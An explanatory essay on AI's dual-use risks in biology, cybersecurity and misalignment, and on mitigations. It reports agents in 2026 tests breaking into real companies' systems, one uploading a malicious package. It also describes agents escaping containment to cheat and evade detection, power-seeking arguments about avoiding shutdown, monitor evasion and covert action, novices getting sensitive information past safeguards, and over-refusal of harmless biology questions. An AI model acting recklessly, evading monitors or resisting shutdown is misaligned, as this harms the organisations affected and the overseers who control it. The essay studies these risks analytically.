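*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology worked on difficult problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had attempted, though this comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. AI alone often did better than the novices using it, so the novices were not getting the most out of it. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the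 models' safeguards.

The results were very different when people had to do laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. For eight weeks they worked without a teacher in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus. The virus they tried to make was harmless and is used in gene therapy. The AI developers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

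That difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse. AI users did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. The range is this wide because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

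Many readers concluded that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits this explanation. But bad advice was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) examines participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task that required a correct plan, made at a computer, before any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 of the AI users as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor manual skill was the problem. But only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate among people with one was about 41%, not 21%. The models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants, so a new trial might find more uplift.

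In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that inexperience is a poor defence. They think an untrained person can learn individual laboratory techniques within weeks, as many teenagers do, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. They are probably right about the individual techniques. But only nine of Active Site's 153 novices finished the core tasks in eight weeks, so combining the techniques is evidently much harder than learning each one.

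Laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimates deserve some caution, because experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI users in Active Site's trial to succeed, about five times the actual figure.

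Machines may eventually do the laboratory work that novices find hard. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. Turner (2026) warns in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such laboratories reduce the practical expertise a user needs. But people had to build AutoDNA, prepare its chemicals and help when equipment failed, and nobody has measured how much it would help a novice.

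People who already have some training may be a greater concern than novices, because they can work in a laboratory and are better at noticing when an AI model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts can use AI to cross into neighbouring fields. Anthropic tested this with a beneficial task, in which five biologists planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 that teams with specialists in plant disease scored only slightly higher than teams without them, and that the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists. The exercise was small and took place on paper. Still, a model that lets a general biologist do a specialist's work for a farmer could do the same for an attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic also reported that it had blocked five cases of worrying biological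 research with Claude. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the users in these cases were scientists.

Anthropic could not be sure whether Mythos 5.1 would significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It assumed the model might, and protected it accordingly. It also concluded that the model could not replace the few leading specialists a team would need to make a new kind of weapon, because it had few original ideas and made errors that only an expert would catch. Epoch AI found much the same weaknesses when it gave models its own research to do, so improvements that make AI a better scientist would probably also make it more able to help create a new kind of weapon.

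### One discovery, two users

Someone planning a biological attack has to turn knowledge into something physical. A software attack doesn't require that step, because the attack is itself a program.

Defenders and attackers do the same work to find a flaw in software, a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its developers never intended. For instance, a program might set aside room for a 100-character name without checking that the name fits. A longer name then spills into other parts of the computer's memory, where it can change what the computer does next. To find such a mistake, a person or an AI model has to read the code, guess where it might fail and test the guess. A defender then writes a patch to correct the flaw, while an attacker writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

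Claude Mythos Preview was so good at this work that Anthropic did not release it to the public in April 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers ways into essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. When Anthropic launched a successor in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that such models had helped defenders secure critical software but could also do serious damage without safeguards.

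The model has also found a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and proves who sent them. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was designed to resist future quantum computers and was a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had examined it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

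Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving the strength makes an attack far more than twice as easy. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps, roughly 18 billion billion times as many as the 2^64 needed at 64 bits. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). Nobody had yet put HAWK into use, so the discovery did only good. If the same attack had appeared ten years after banks and governments adopted HAWK, they would have had to replace it everywhere while criminals tried to use the attack.

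Most software flaws are in programs that people already use, and AI is now finding them in great numbers. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reported more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so if the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, to about 1,400.

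Large companies can sometimes keep up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). But many other programs depend on a few maintainers, some of them volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) described VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on, but a maintainer who receives hundreds has to check each one before changing any code.

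### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The gap between finding and fixing a flaw matters because attackers may find the flaw before it is fixed. Suppose defenders discover a flaw today and need 60 days to write a patch and get it to every user. If attackers would need 90 days to find the flaw, the patch arrives first. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when AI speeds up only part of this process.

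| | Attackers find the flaw after | The patch reaches users after | Users are exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90 days | 60 days | 0 days |
| AI speeds up finding | 5 days | 60 days | 55 days |
| AI speeds up finding and fixing | 5 days | 4 days | 0 days |

In the second row, AI has given both sides the same skill, but only the attackers have gained from it. Defenders gain if they can also write, test and install patches faster, or if they get the AI first and use the head start well. Installing is often the slowest part. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may keep a scanner running for fifteen years on software its manufacturer no longer supports.

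Defenders have some lasting advantages. They own the code and can search it for flaws before release, when attackers cannot yet reach it. A program also contains a limited number of flaws, so if AI finds and removes them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually have fewer to exploit. However, defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. A published patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then attack people who have not updated. AI is therefore likely to favour attackers for a while, especially against old and neglected systems, and may favour defenders later.

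Defence is harder in biology than in software. Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Software companies can send a patch to a billion devices in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a billion people that quickly. Better ventilation and early-warning systems would help against any germ, known or new, but governments would have to install them before an attack.

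### Agents that do not give up

So far, the harm has come from people who want to cause it. A misaligned AI system can do harm without any such person.

An agent's usefulness and its danger both come from how much it can do without supervision. It is useful largely because it persists. When its code fails a test, it tries again, perhaps fifty times, without asking for help. If it has misunderstood the task, it may persist just as long in doing the wrong thing. A chatbot with the same misunderstanding would give a bad answer that a person could ignore, whereas an agent may have deleted files before anyone can step in. Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that people will build powerful agents because they are more useful, economically and scientifically, and that this also makes them more powerful in the wrong hands.

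In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations while developers were testing how well they could attack imitation networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four such cases involving Claude models. The testers had told the models that everything was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, where anyone could have downloaded it.

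Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned even though the testers had told them something false. It found that the models had seen evidence that the systems were real, given it too little weight and carried on recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing. The assessment did not cover a separate incident reported by British government testers. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

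These incidents are good evidence that a capable agent can act on a mistaken belief and do real damage, but weaker evidence about what agents would do in ordinary work, because the testers had asked the models to break into computers. A person would probably have stopped to ask whether the network was real. Training that rewards an agent for completing tasks may discourage it from stopping to ask, because doing so leaves the task unfinished.

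### Whether most goals reward gaining power

Some theorists expect a danger worse than recklessness: a sufficiently intelligent system might seek power even if its makers never mentioned power and its final goal sounded harmless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims would help with almost any final goal. A machine built to cure cancer and one built to win at chess can both do more if they keep running, acquire more computing power and prevent anyone from changing their goals.

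Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to being switched off, and the right door lets it choose any of nine other outcomes. If the agent's goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the right door nine times out of ten. An agent that knows its goal and pursues it perfectly will therefore usually avoid being switched off, although it has no particular wish to survive. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

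The theorem assumes that goals are picked at random and pursued perfectly, and neither is true of real systems. A developer who trains a model to accept being switched off is trying to produce a goal that would be rare under those assumptions. The theorem cannot show whether such training works, so that has to be tested by experiment.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes a related criticism of pessimists who argue that a model trained on many different tasks will learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and will go on to seek power over people. He thinks they mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof, in particular by assuming that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be stranger and more varied than that. Models pick up many humanlike motives and characters from the enormous amount of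 human writing they learn from, and later training strengthens some of these more than others.

This objection weakens the claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power, but Amodei doesn't conclude that they are safe. He thinks it plausible that training will sometimes produce a dangerous character by accident. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction or carry a moral idea to a monstrous conclusion. The intrusions of 2026 fit his view better than the simple theory, since the models seem to have been careless about what was real rather than seeking power for later use. But the models of 2026 are worse at long-term planning than the systems the theory describes, so their behaviour can't refute it. Further training might also make AI systems more single-minded, because an agent that keeps to its goal completes more tasks.

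Hassabis told Perrigo that the size of this risk is unknown. He argued that the disagreement among leading researchers suggests nobody understands the risk well enough to quantify it. He thought controlling such systems might prove easier than expected, but he still saw a significant risk.

### Why the harm may come first

Even if an ability eventually does much more good than harm, the harm may come first. A new drug needs years of testing and approval, whereas an attacker can act without either. Attackers can also tolerate more failure. Breaking into one company out of ten is a success for a criminal, but a medicine that worked in one patient out of ten and injured the rest would never reach the market.

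Institutions that slow down the benefits of AI usually do so to prevent harm, and their delays mainly affect people who follow the rules. If AI made both good and bad projects ten times faster to design, the good ones would still have to wait for regulators, insurers and cautious customers. For years, people would face a new danger while seeing little of the benefit.

Attackers also face delays. They need money and materials, they have to avoid the police, and in biology they need a laboratory and someone who can work in it. Active Site's trial suggests that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle in 2025. Some benefits also arrive quickly. Forecasters could use a better hurricane model within a season, and HAWK's designers acted on the attack against it within a day. The delay between attack and defence is most worrying when an attack requires only a computer but the defence requires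 thousands of organisations to make changes, as with the old software in hospitals and power stations.

### What limits the danger now

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which judges how dangerous misalignment already is. The *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to be good at acting in secret, that they were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they did have such misalignment.

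METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. It had less confidence in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

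What this means for stronger systems depends on how the reasons fit together. Roughly, the risk is the product of three probabilities:

Risk = M × C × F

Let M be the probability that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, C the probability that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and F the probability that the safeguards would then fail. The risk of catastrophe is M × C × F. Suppose, for illustration, that M is 10%, C is 0.1% and F is 50%. The risk is then 1 in 20,000, and it is this low mainly because C is so low. If a later model raises C to 20% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 100. To keep it at 1 in 20,000, developers would have to cut M × F by a factor of 200, from 5% to 0.025%.

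The other two probabilities may also change. A more capable model might be better at evading its monitors, which would raise F, or at noticing when it is being tested, which would make M harder to estimate. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that models may be better at acting secretly than it believes and may recognise tests more often. It also warns that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. After the period that METR reviewed, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better at acting covertly than earlier models, though it did not think this raised the overall risk.

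None of this shows that stronger systems will be misaligned. METR found the evidence for Anthropic's alignment training inadequate, but did not find that the training fails. Stronger AI might also help researchers inspect and monitor other models, which would reduce M and F while C rises. If abilities grew gradually, developers might see warning signs in time to respond, but they can rely on this only if their tests would detect the signs. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

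## Can the benefits be had without the dangerous abilities?

If danger grows with ability, developers might avoid some of it by building AI that has the useful abilities but not the harmful ones. They could build narrow systems instead of general agents, keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, let only trusted people use the riskiest abilities, or develop protective technology first. The danger can come from misuse, in which a person directs an AI system at a harmful goal, or from independent action, in which a misaligned system does harm that nobody asked for. Most of these approaches work much better against one than the other.

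### Tools instead of agents

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks people can fairly easily control a system that has only one of these properties. AlphaGo, for example, beat the world's best Go players but can do nothing except play Go. A program that bids in auctions acts by itself but is neither general nor very intelligent. Systems with two of the properties need more care. Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three, and to let companies build the rest, which he calls Tool AI.

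He expects people to lose surprisingly little this way. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he writes that the world already has biologists and nuclear physicists, so it could give them better tools instead of building artificial scientists. Engineers could also join several limited programs into one capable system and keep people in charge of what passes between the parts. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

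Tool AI mainly protects against AI acting on its own, because a program that can only predict protein shapes cannot break into a computer network. It does much less to prevent misuse. The program that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals turned into a search for poisons, for example, was narrow. Aguirre recognises that someone who now has to hire and persuade a team of chemists might one day need only a good tool, so he wants strong limits on which systems developers may release to the public.

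### An AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would keep AI's generality and intelligence but give up its autonomy. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) described recent agents that had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. He thinks current training methods encourage such behaviour because models first learn to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes deceive, and are then rewarded for producing results that people like.

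*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. If a doctor asked whether a drug would shrink a tumour, the system would only give a probability and its reasons. Bengio and his colleagues hope it could speed up research, check the actions that agents propose, and help people build more powerful AI safely.

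*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could keep such a system from developing goals. The training data would separate facts from things people say. The sentence "the earth is flat" would be recorded as something a certain person wrote on a certain date, so the system would have to explain why people write such things instead of learning to write them. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects. If developers rewarded an election forecaster whenever its published forecasts came true, it might learn to publish forecasts that swayed voters. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data that its forecasts could not change.

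The system would also check its own answers and the actions of other AI systems. Let p be the predicted probability of harm if an action goes ahead, and q the probability if it does not. The system would block the action when

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)] > α

where α is a limit that people choose. Suppose an action would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With natural logarithms, the left side is about 2.3, so the system would block the action if α were 1 and allow it if α were 3.

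Such a check is of little use if the system underestimates harm. The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. For the check to miss a catastrophe, the predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions at once, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. Suppose a catastrophe required ten such errors, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the errors were independent, the chance of all ten would be 1 in 10 billion, but if a single gap in the data caused them all, it could be as high as 1 in 10. The proof doesn't cover harm that results from missing data, which is a serious omission for a system meant to warn about new dangers.

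Nobody has yet built the full system. The paper lists the requirements for the program that separates facts from claims, but does not include such a program. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 with $40 million from donors, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. These will first monitor other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini.

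Both papers acknowledge that even a perfect Scientist AI would need other safeguards against misuse. Someone could ask it how to build a weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, following its answer and reporting the result.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering directly targets misuse. Developers remove documents about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. Usually, they instead train a model on everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model.

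*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological threats, using a two-stage filter on the training documents. A simple program first searched each document for words from a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90% of documents passed. A second program, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then judged whether the remaining documents were really about the dangerous subject. This second stage spared harmless texts that used the same words, such as a hospital leaflet about infections, and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped it and removed everything the word list caught, about 8% of the documents.

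They then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and no better than chance on the harder version of the test. The researchers found no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

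These results are impressive, but the models were small and would have been weak assistants even without the filter. Standard tests may also miss the loss of specialised skills, as the researchers concede. A vaccine designer, for example, needs much of the knowledge that the filter removes. Filtering also offers little protection if someone supplies the missing information, because the filtered models could still answer questions when given the relevant text. Other safeguards reduced this problem, though no combination resisted every attack.

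Narrow models raise the same problem. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn the patterns in protein sequences. Larger models of this kind normally predict the effects of mutations better. Without the viral data, the larger models made 99% of the usual improvement on other proteins but only 36% on viral ones. The filter was quite selective, but modest retraining on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance.

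Filtering is also easier for some dangers than for others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Software security is particularly hard because a programmer uses the same skills to find a flaw as to avoid one, so removing those skills would make the model write worse code. Filtering does little about the danger of a model acting independently. At most, a misaligned agent would know less about how to make a weapon. O'Brien and his colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not general tendencies such as recklessness.

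Researchers are trying to remove dangerous knowledge more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, and that removing whole documents can throw away a lot of useful text. It examines removing individual words and word fragments instead. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers confined knowledge of a subject to one part of a neural network, which developers could then delete. They worked with small models and harmless subjects, such as Spanish. If the method works on large models, a developer could train one model and release two versions, with the dangerous knowledge only in the version for trusted scientists.

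### Letting only some people in

Developers already reserve some abilities for trusted users. Hassabis told Perrigo that the problem is how to give these technologies to people who would cure diseases while keeping them from people who would do harm. He called it "a really hard conundrum to solve".

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and medicine, to organisations that apply for access. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get it since September 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). OpenAI had already opened it to selected developers and US government partners who work on defence against biological attacks (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In October it added free or subsidised access for some university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a similar programme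 for security.

People without special access get a model that refuses some requests, and the refusals often affect harmless work, partly because attackers are rare. If 10 of a million people who ask a model about biology are planning an attack, a filter that blocks 90% of attackers and 2% of everyone else would stop 9 attackers and about 20,000 honest people. Vetting helps because it exempts people the developer has already checked.

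Anthropic has had trouble deciding how much to block. In August 2026 it made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. The next month it said that its latest models had stronger safeguards against biological research that could also help make weapons (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*).

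The biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick ran into those safeguards later that month. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), they describe asking several models how saponin, a soap-like substance from plants, breaks open human cells in patients' samples. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA so that they can detect microbes more easily. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Four downloadable models answered, and Quick, an expert on the subject, scored their answers between 60% and 85%. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The comparison cost less than five dollars in usage fees. It shows how easily a user whom one company refuses can turn to another model. But the test was very small, with one question and one judge, and a good answer about saponin does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon.

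Downloadable models, also called open-weight models, are a serious problem for any restriction on access, because anyone can copy and change them and their developers cannot take the copies back. Hassabis said of such a model that "the whole world can use it for anything". O'Brien and his colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are about six to twelve months behind the best restricted ones. A laboratory that restricts a dangerous ability may delay its spread by only a year or less. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, as Project Glasswing set out to do, but far too short to improve the ventilation of most public buildings. If developers of downloadable models filtered their training data or stopped releasing their strongest systems, restrictions elsewhere would stay effective for longer.

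Vetting can also let the wrong people in. The five worrying cases that Anthropic blocked all involved scientists, as Gounder notes, so a profession or a university address is not enough to justify access. A stricter scheme would examine the project as well as the person, but it would take up more of scientists' time. Vetting users doesn't prevent AI agents from acting on their own. The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 did so during developers' own tests, with no customer involved.

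### Protection first

The order in which inventions arrive may matter more than who can use them. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. Under this approach, called differential technology development, people may still eventually invent most things that are possible. For example, a system that detects new germs in city sewage would be most valuable if it were already working when someone first became able to engineer one.

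Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a version of this idea in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wanted people to build technology quickly but favour whatever makes defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, better vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He preferred defences that no central authority has to control. Clean air, for example, protects everyone in a room without anyone having to decide who can be trusted.

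AI companies have taken up the idea of defensive acceleration. OpenAI uses the term for its biodefence programme, and Hassabis told Perrigo that Google DeepMind might have a moral duty to work on biosecurity and cyber defence. Amodei thinks that faster approval of medicines could help with biodefence too. Aguirre wants the US government to pay for a national effort to rewrite important software with AI so that it could be mathematically proved secure.

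Such defences work against misuse and, to some extent, against independent action, because a secure network keeps out a misaligned agent as well as a criminal. They may fail against a superintelligence that finds an attack nobody has imagined. Buterin regarded superintelligence as a harder problem and hoped people might keep up by working more closely with AI, eventually through devices that connect it to the brain.

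Defensive research can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, scientists who prepare a vaccine for a future strain of a virus have to work out what that strain might look like. Few customers will pay to prevent a pandemic that may never happen, so governments would have to fund much of the work. Defensive acceleration still burdens honest users the least of the four approaches, because it takes nothing away from them.

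### Do the largest benefits need general agents?

Aguirre's proposal would be easy to accept if narrow systems could deliver nearly all the benefits. Narrow systems have already produced protein predictions and better weather forecasts, which supports his case. But in both cases developers had a large archive of past examples and a clear way to score predictions, and many other problems have neither.

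Mathematics is the best evidence on the other side. In July 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. In 2026 general models solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

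One of them was a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if someone places a given number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid of 10,000 points with neighbours one unit apart, there are 19,800 such pairs. Choosing the spacing more cleverly, so that many diagonal distances equal one unit, gives more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such a grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

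By July 2026, a counterexample found with the model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about polynomials, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n, the number of yes-or-no choices in the puzzle. OpenAI released one refutation. Anthropic published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

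Ordinary researchers can get such help too. Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the shortest way to connect all the points in a network, which had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, by their own account, GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and they verified, simplified and clarified them.

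| Achievement | Kind of system | Need to act outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes | Narrow | None |
| Predicting hurricane paths | Narrow | None |
| Finding the antibiotic halicin | Narrow | None; people did the laboratory work |
| Unit distance and 3-SAT results | General | Little; people or computers could check the proofs |
| Finding and fixing software flaws on a large scale | General | Considerable; the system has to run and test programs |

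The mathematical discoveries show that some large benefits need generality and intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence that those benefits need autonomy. A model could work on a proof for days on a computer with no internet connection and output only text. Aguirre's rule targets the combination of all three properties, so it might allow such a system, though only with great care. The discoveries count against a stricter policy of building only narrow systems. They also show how closely the benefits and the dangers are connected, since Claude Mythos Preview used the same kind of mathematical skill to break HAWK.

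Medicine is harder to judge. The best-known medical results so far came from narrow systems working with people, and general agents still make poor decisions in research. But agents may improve, and one that could plan experiments, run them in an automated laboratory and learn from failures might find treatments that people with separate tools would find decades later or never. Bengio and his colleagues reply that a system can propose good experiments by calculating which results would be most informative, without pursuing any goal in the world. People could then decide which experiments to run. On present evidence, autonomy mainly adds speed and scale, but nobody knows how many cures depend on that added speed and scale.

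### Why tools turn into agents

Even if tools were enough, people might still build agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents have an economic advantage. A tool has to wait for someone to read its advice and act on it, and as the tool gets faster, the person causes more of the delay. A company that lets its system act directly will finish sooner and spend less on wages, so its competitors will have to do the same. Agents may also learn better, because they can choose what to try next. Bengio and his colleagues also worry that competition favours more autonomous AI, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars.

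An AI agent can work much faster without supervision. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and the agent needs one minute for each. If a person spends ten minutes checking every step, the job takes more than 18 hours. Without the checks, it takes an hour and 40 minutes.

But people don't have to check every step. If only five could cause serious harm, and a person checks just those, the job takes two and a half hours. This keeps most of the speed and leaves people in control of the dangerous steps. It works only if someone can tell in advance which steps are dangerous. The agents that broke into real networks in 2026 mistook them for a simulation, so an agent can't be relied on to judge the danger of its own steps. Bengio proposes a separate system that estimates the risk of each action, which might do better.

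Laws can also change what is profitable. Aguirre wants developers to be liable for any harm done by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with lighter rules for more limited systems. He would also cap the computing power that anyone can use to train or run AI. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips. However, better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips, and a country that ignored the caps might gain an advantage. Bengio and his colleagues conclude that only global coordination can end such a race. They hope countries would agree more easily if safer systems already provided many of the benefits.

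## Is it more dangerous to have advanced AI or to lack it?

People who want to ban or delay the most capable AI often treat a world without it as the safe choice, but others fear that world more than one with advanced AI. Hassabis told Perrigo that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. He compared AI to the cavalry coming to the rescue. On climate change, for example, he doubted that governments would cooperate quickly enough to do much good, so he expected the solution to come from better technology, including new kinds of energy.

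Hassabis's argument also applies to AI safety. If governments cannot cooperate well enough to limit carbon emissions, they may not cooperate well enough to make AI safe either. In the same interview, he said he was kept awake at night by the question of whether countries, companies and researchers would cooperate on standards for AI. Cooperation on AI may be easier in one respect, since only a few companies build the leading systems, while billions of people burn fuel.

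The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) went further in an essay arguing that AI would save the world. He thought that AI would not want to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). In his view, the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI and spread its use for controlling populations. If AI carried no danger of its own, lacking it would plainly be worse. But the agents that broke into real companies in 2026 persisted in a task that nobody wanted done to real companies, even though the agents weren't alive.

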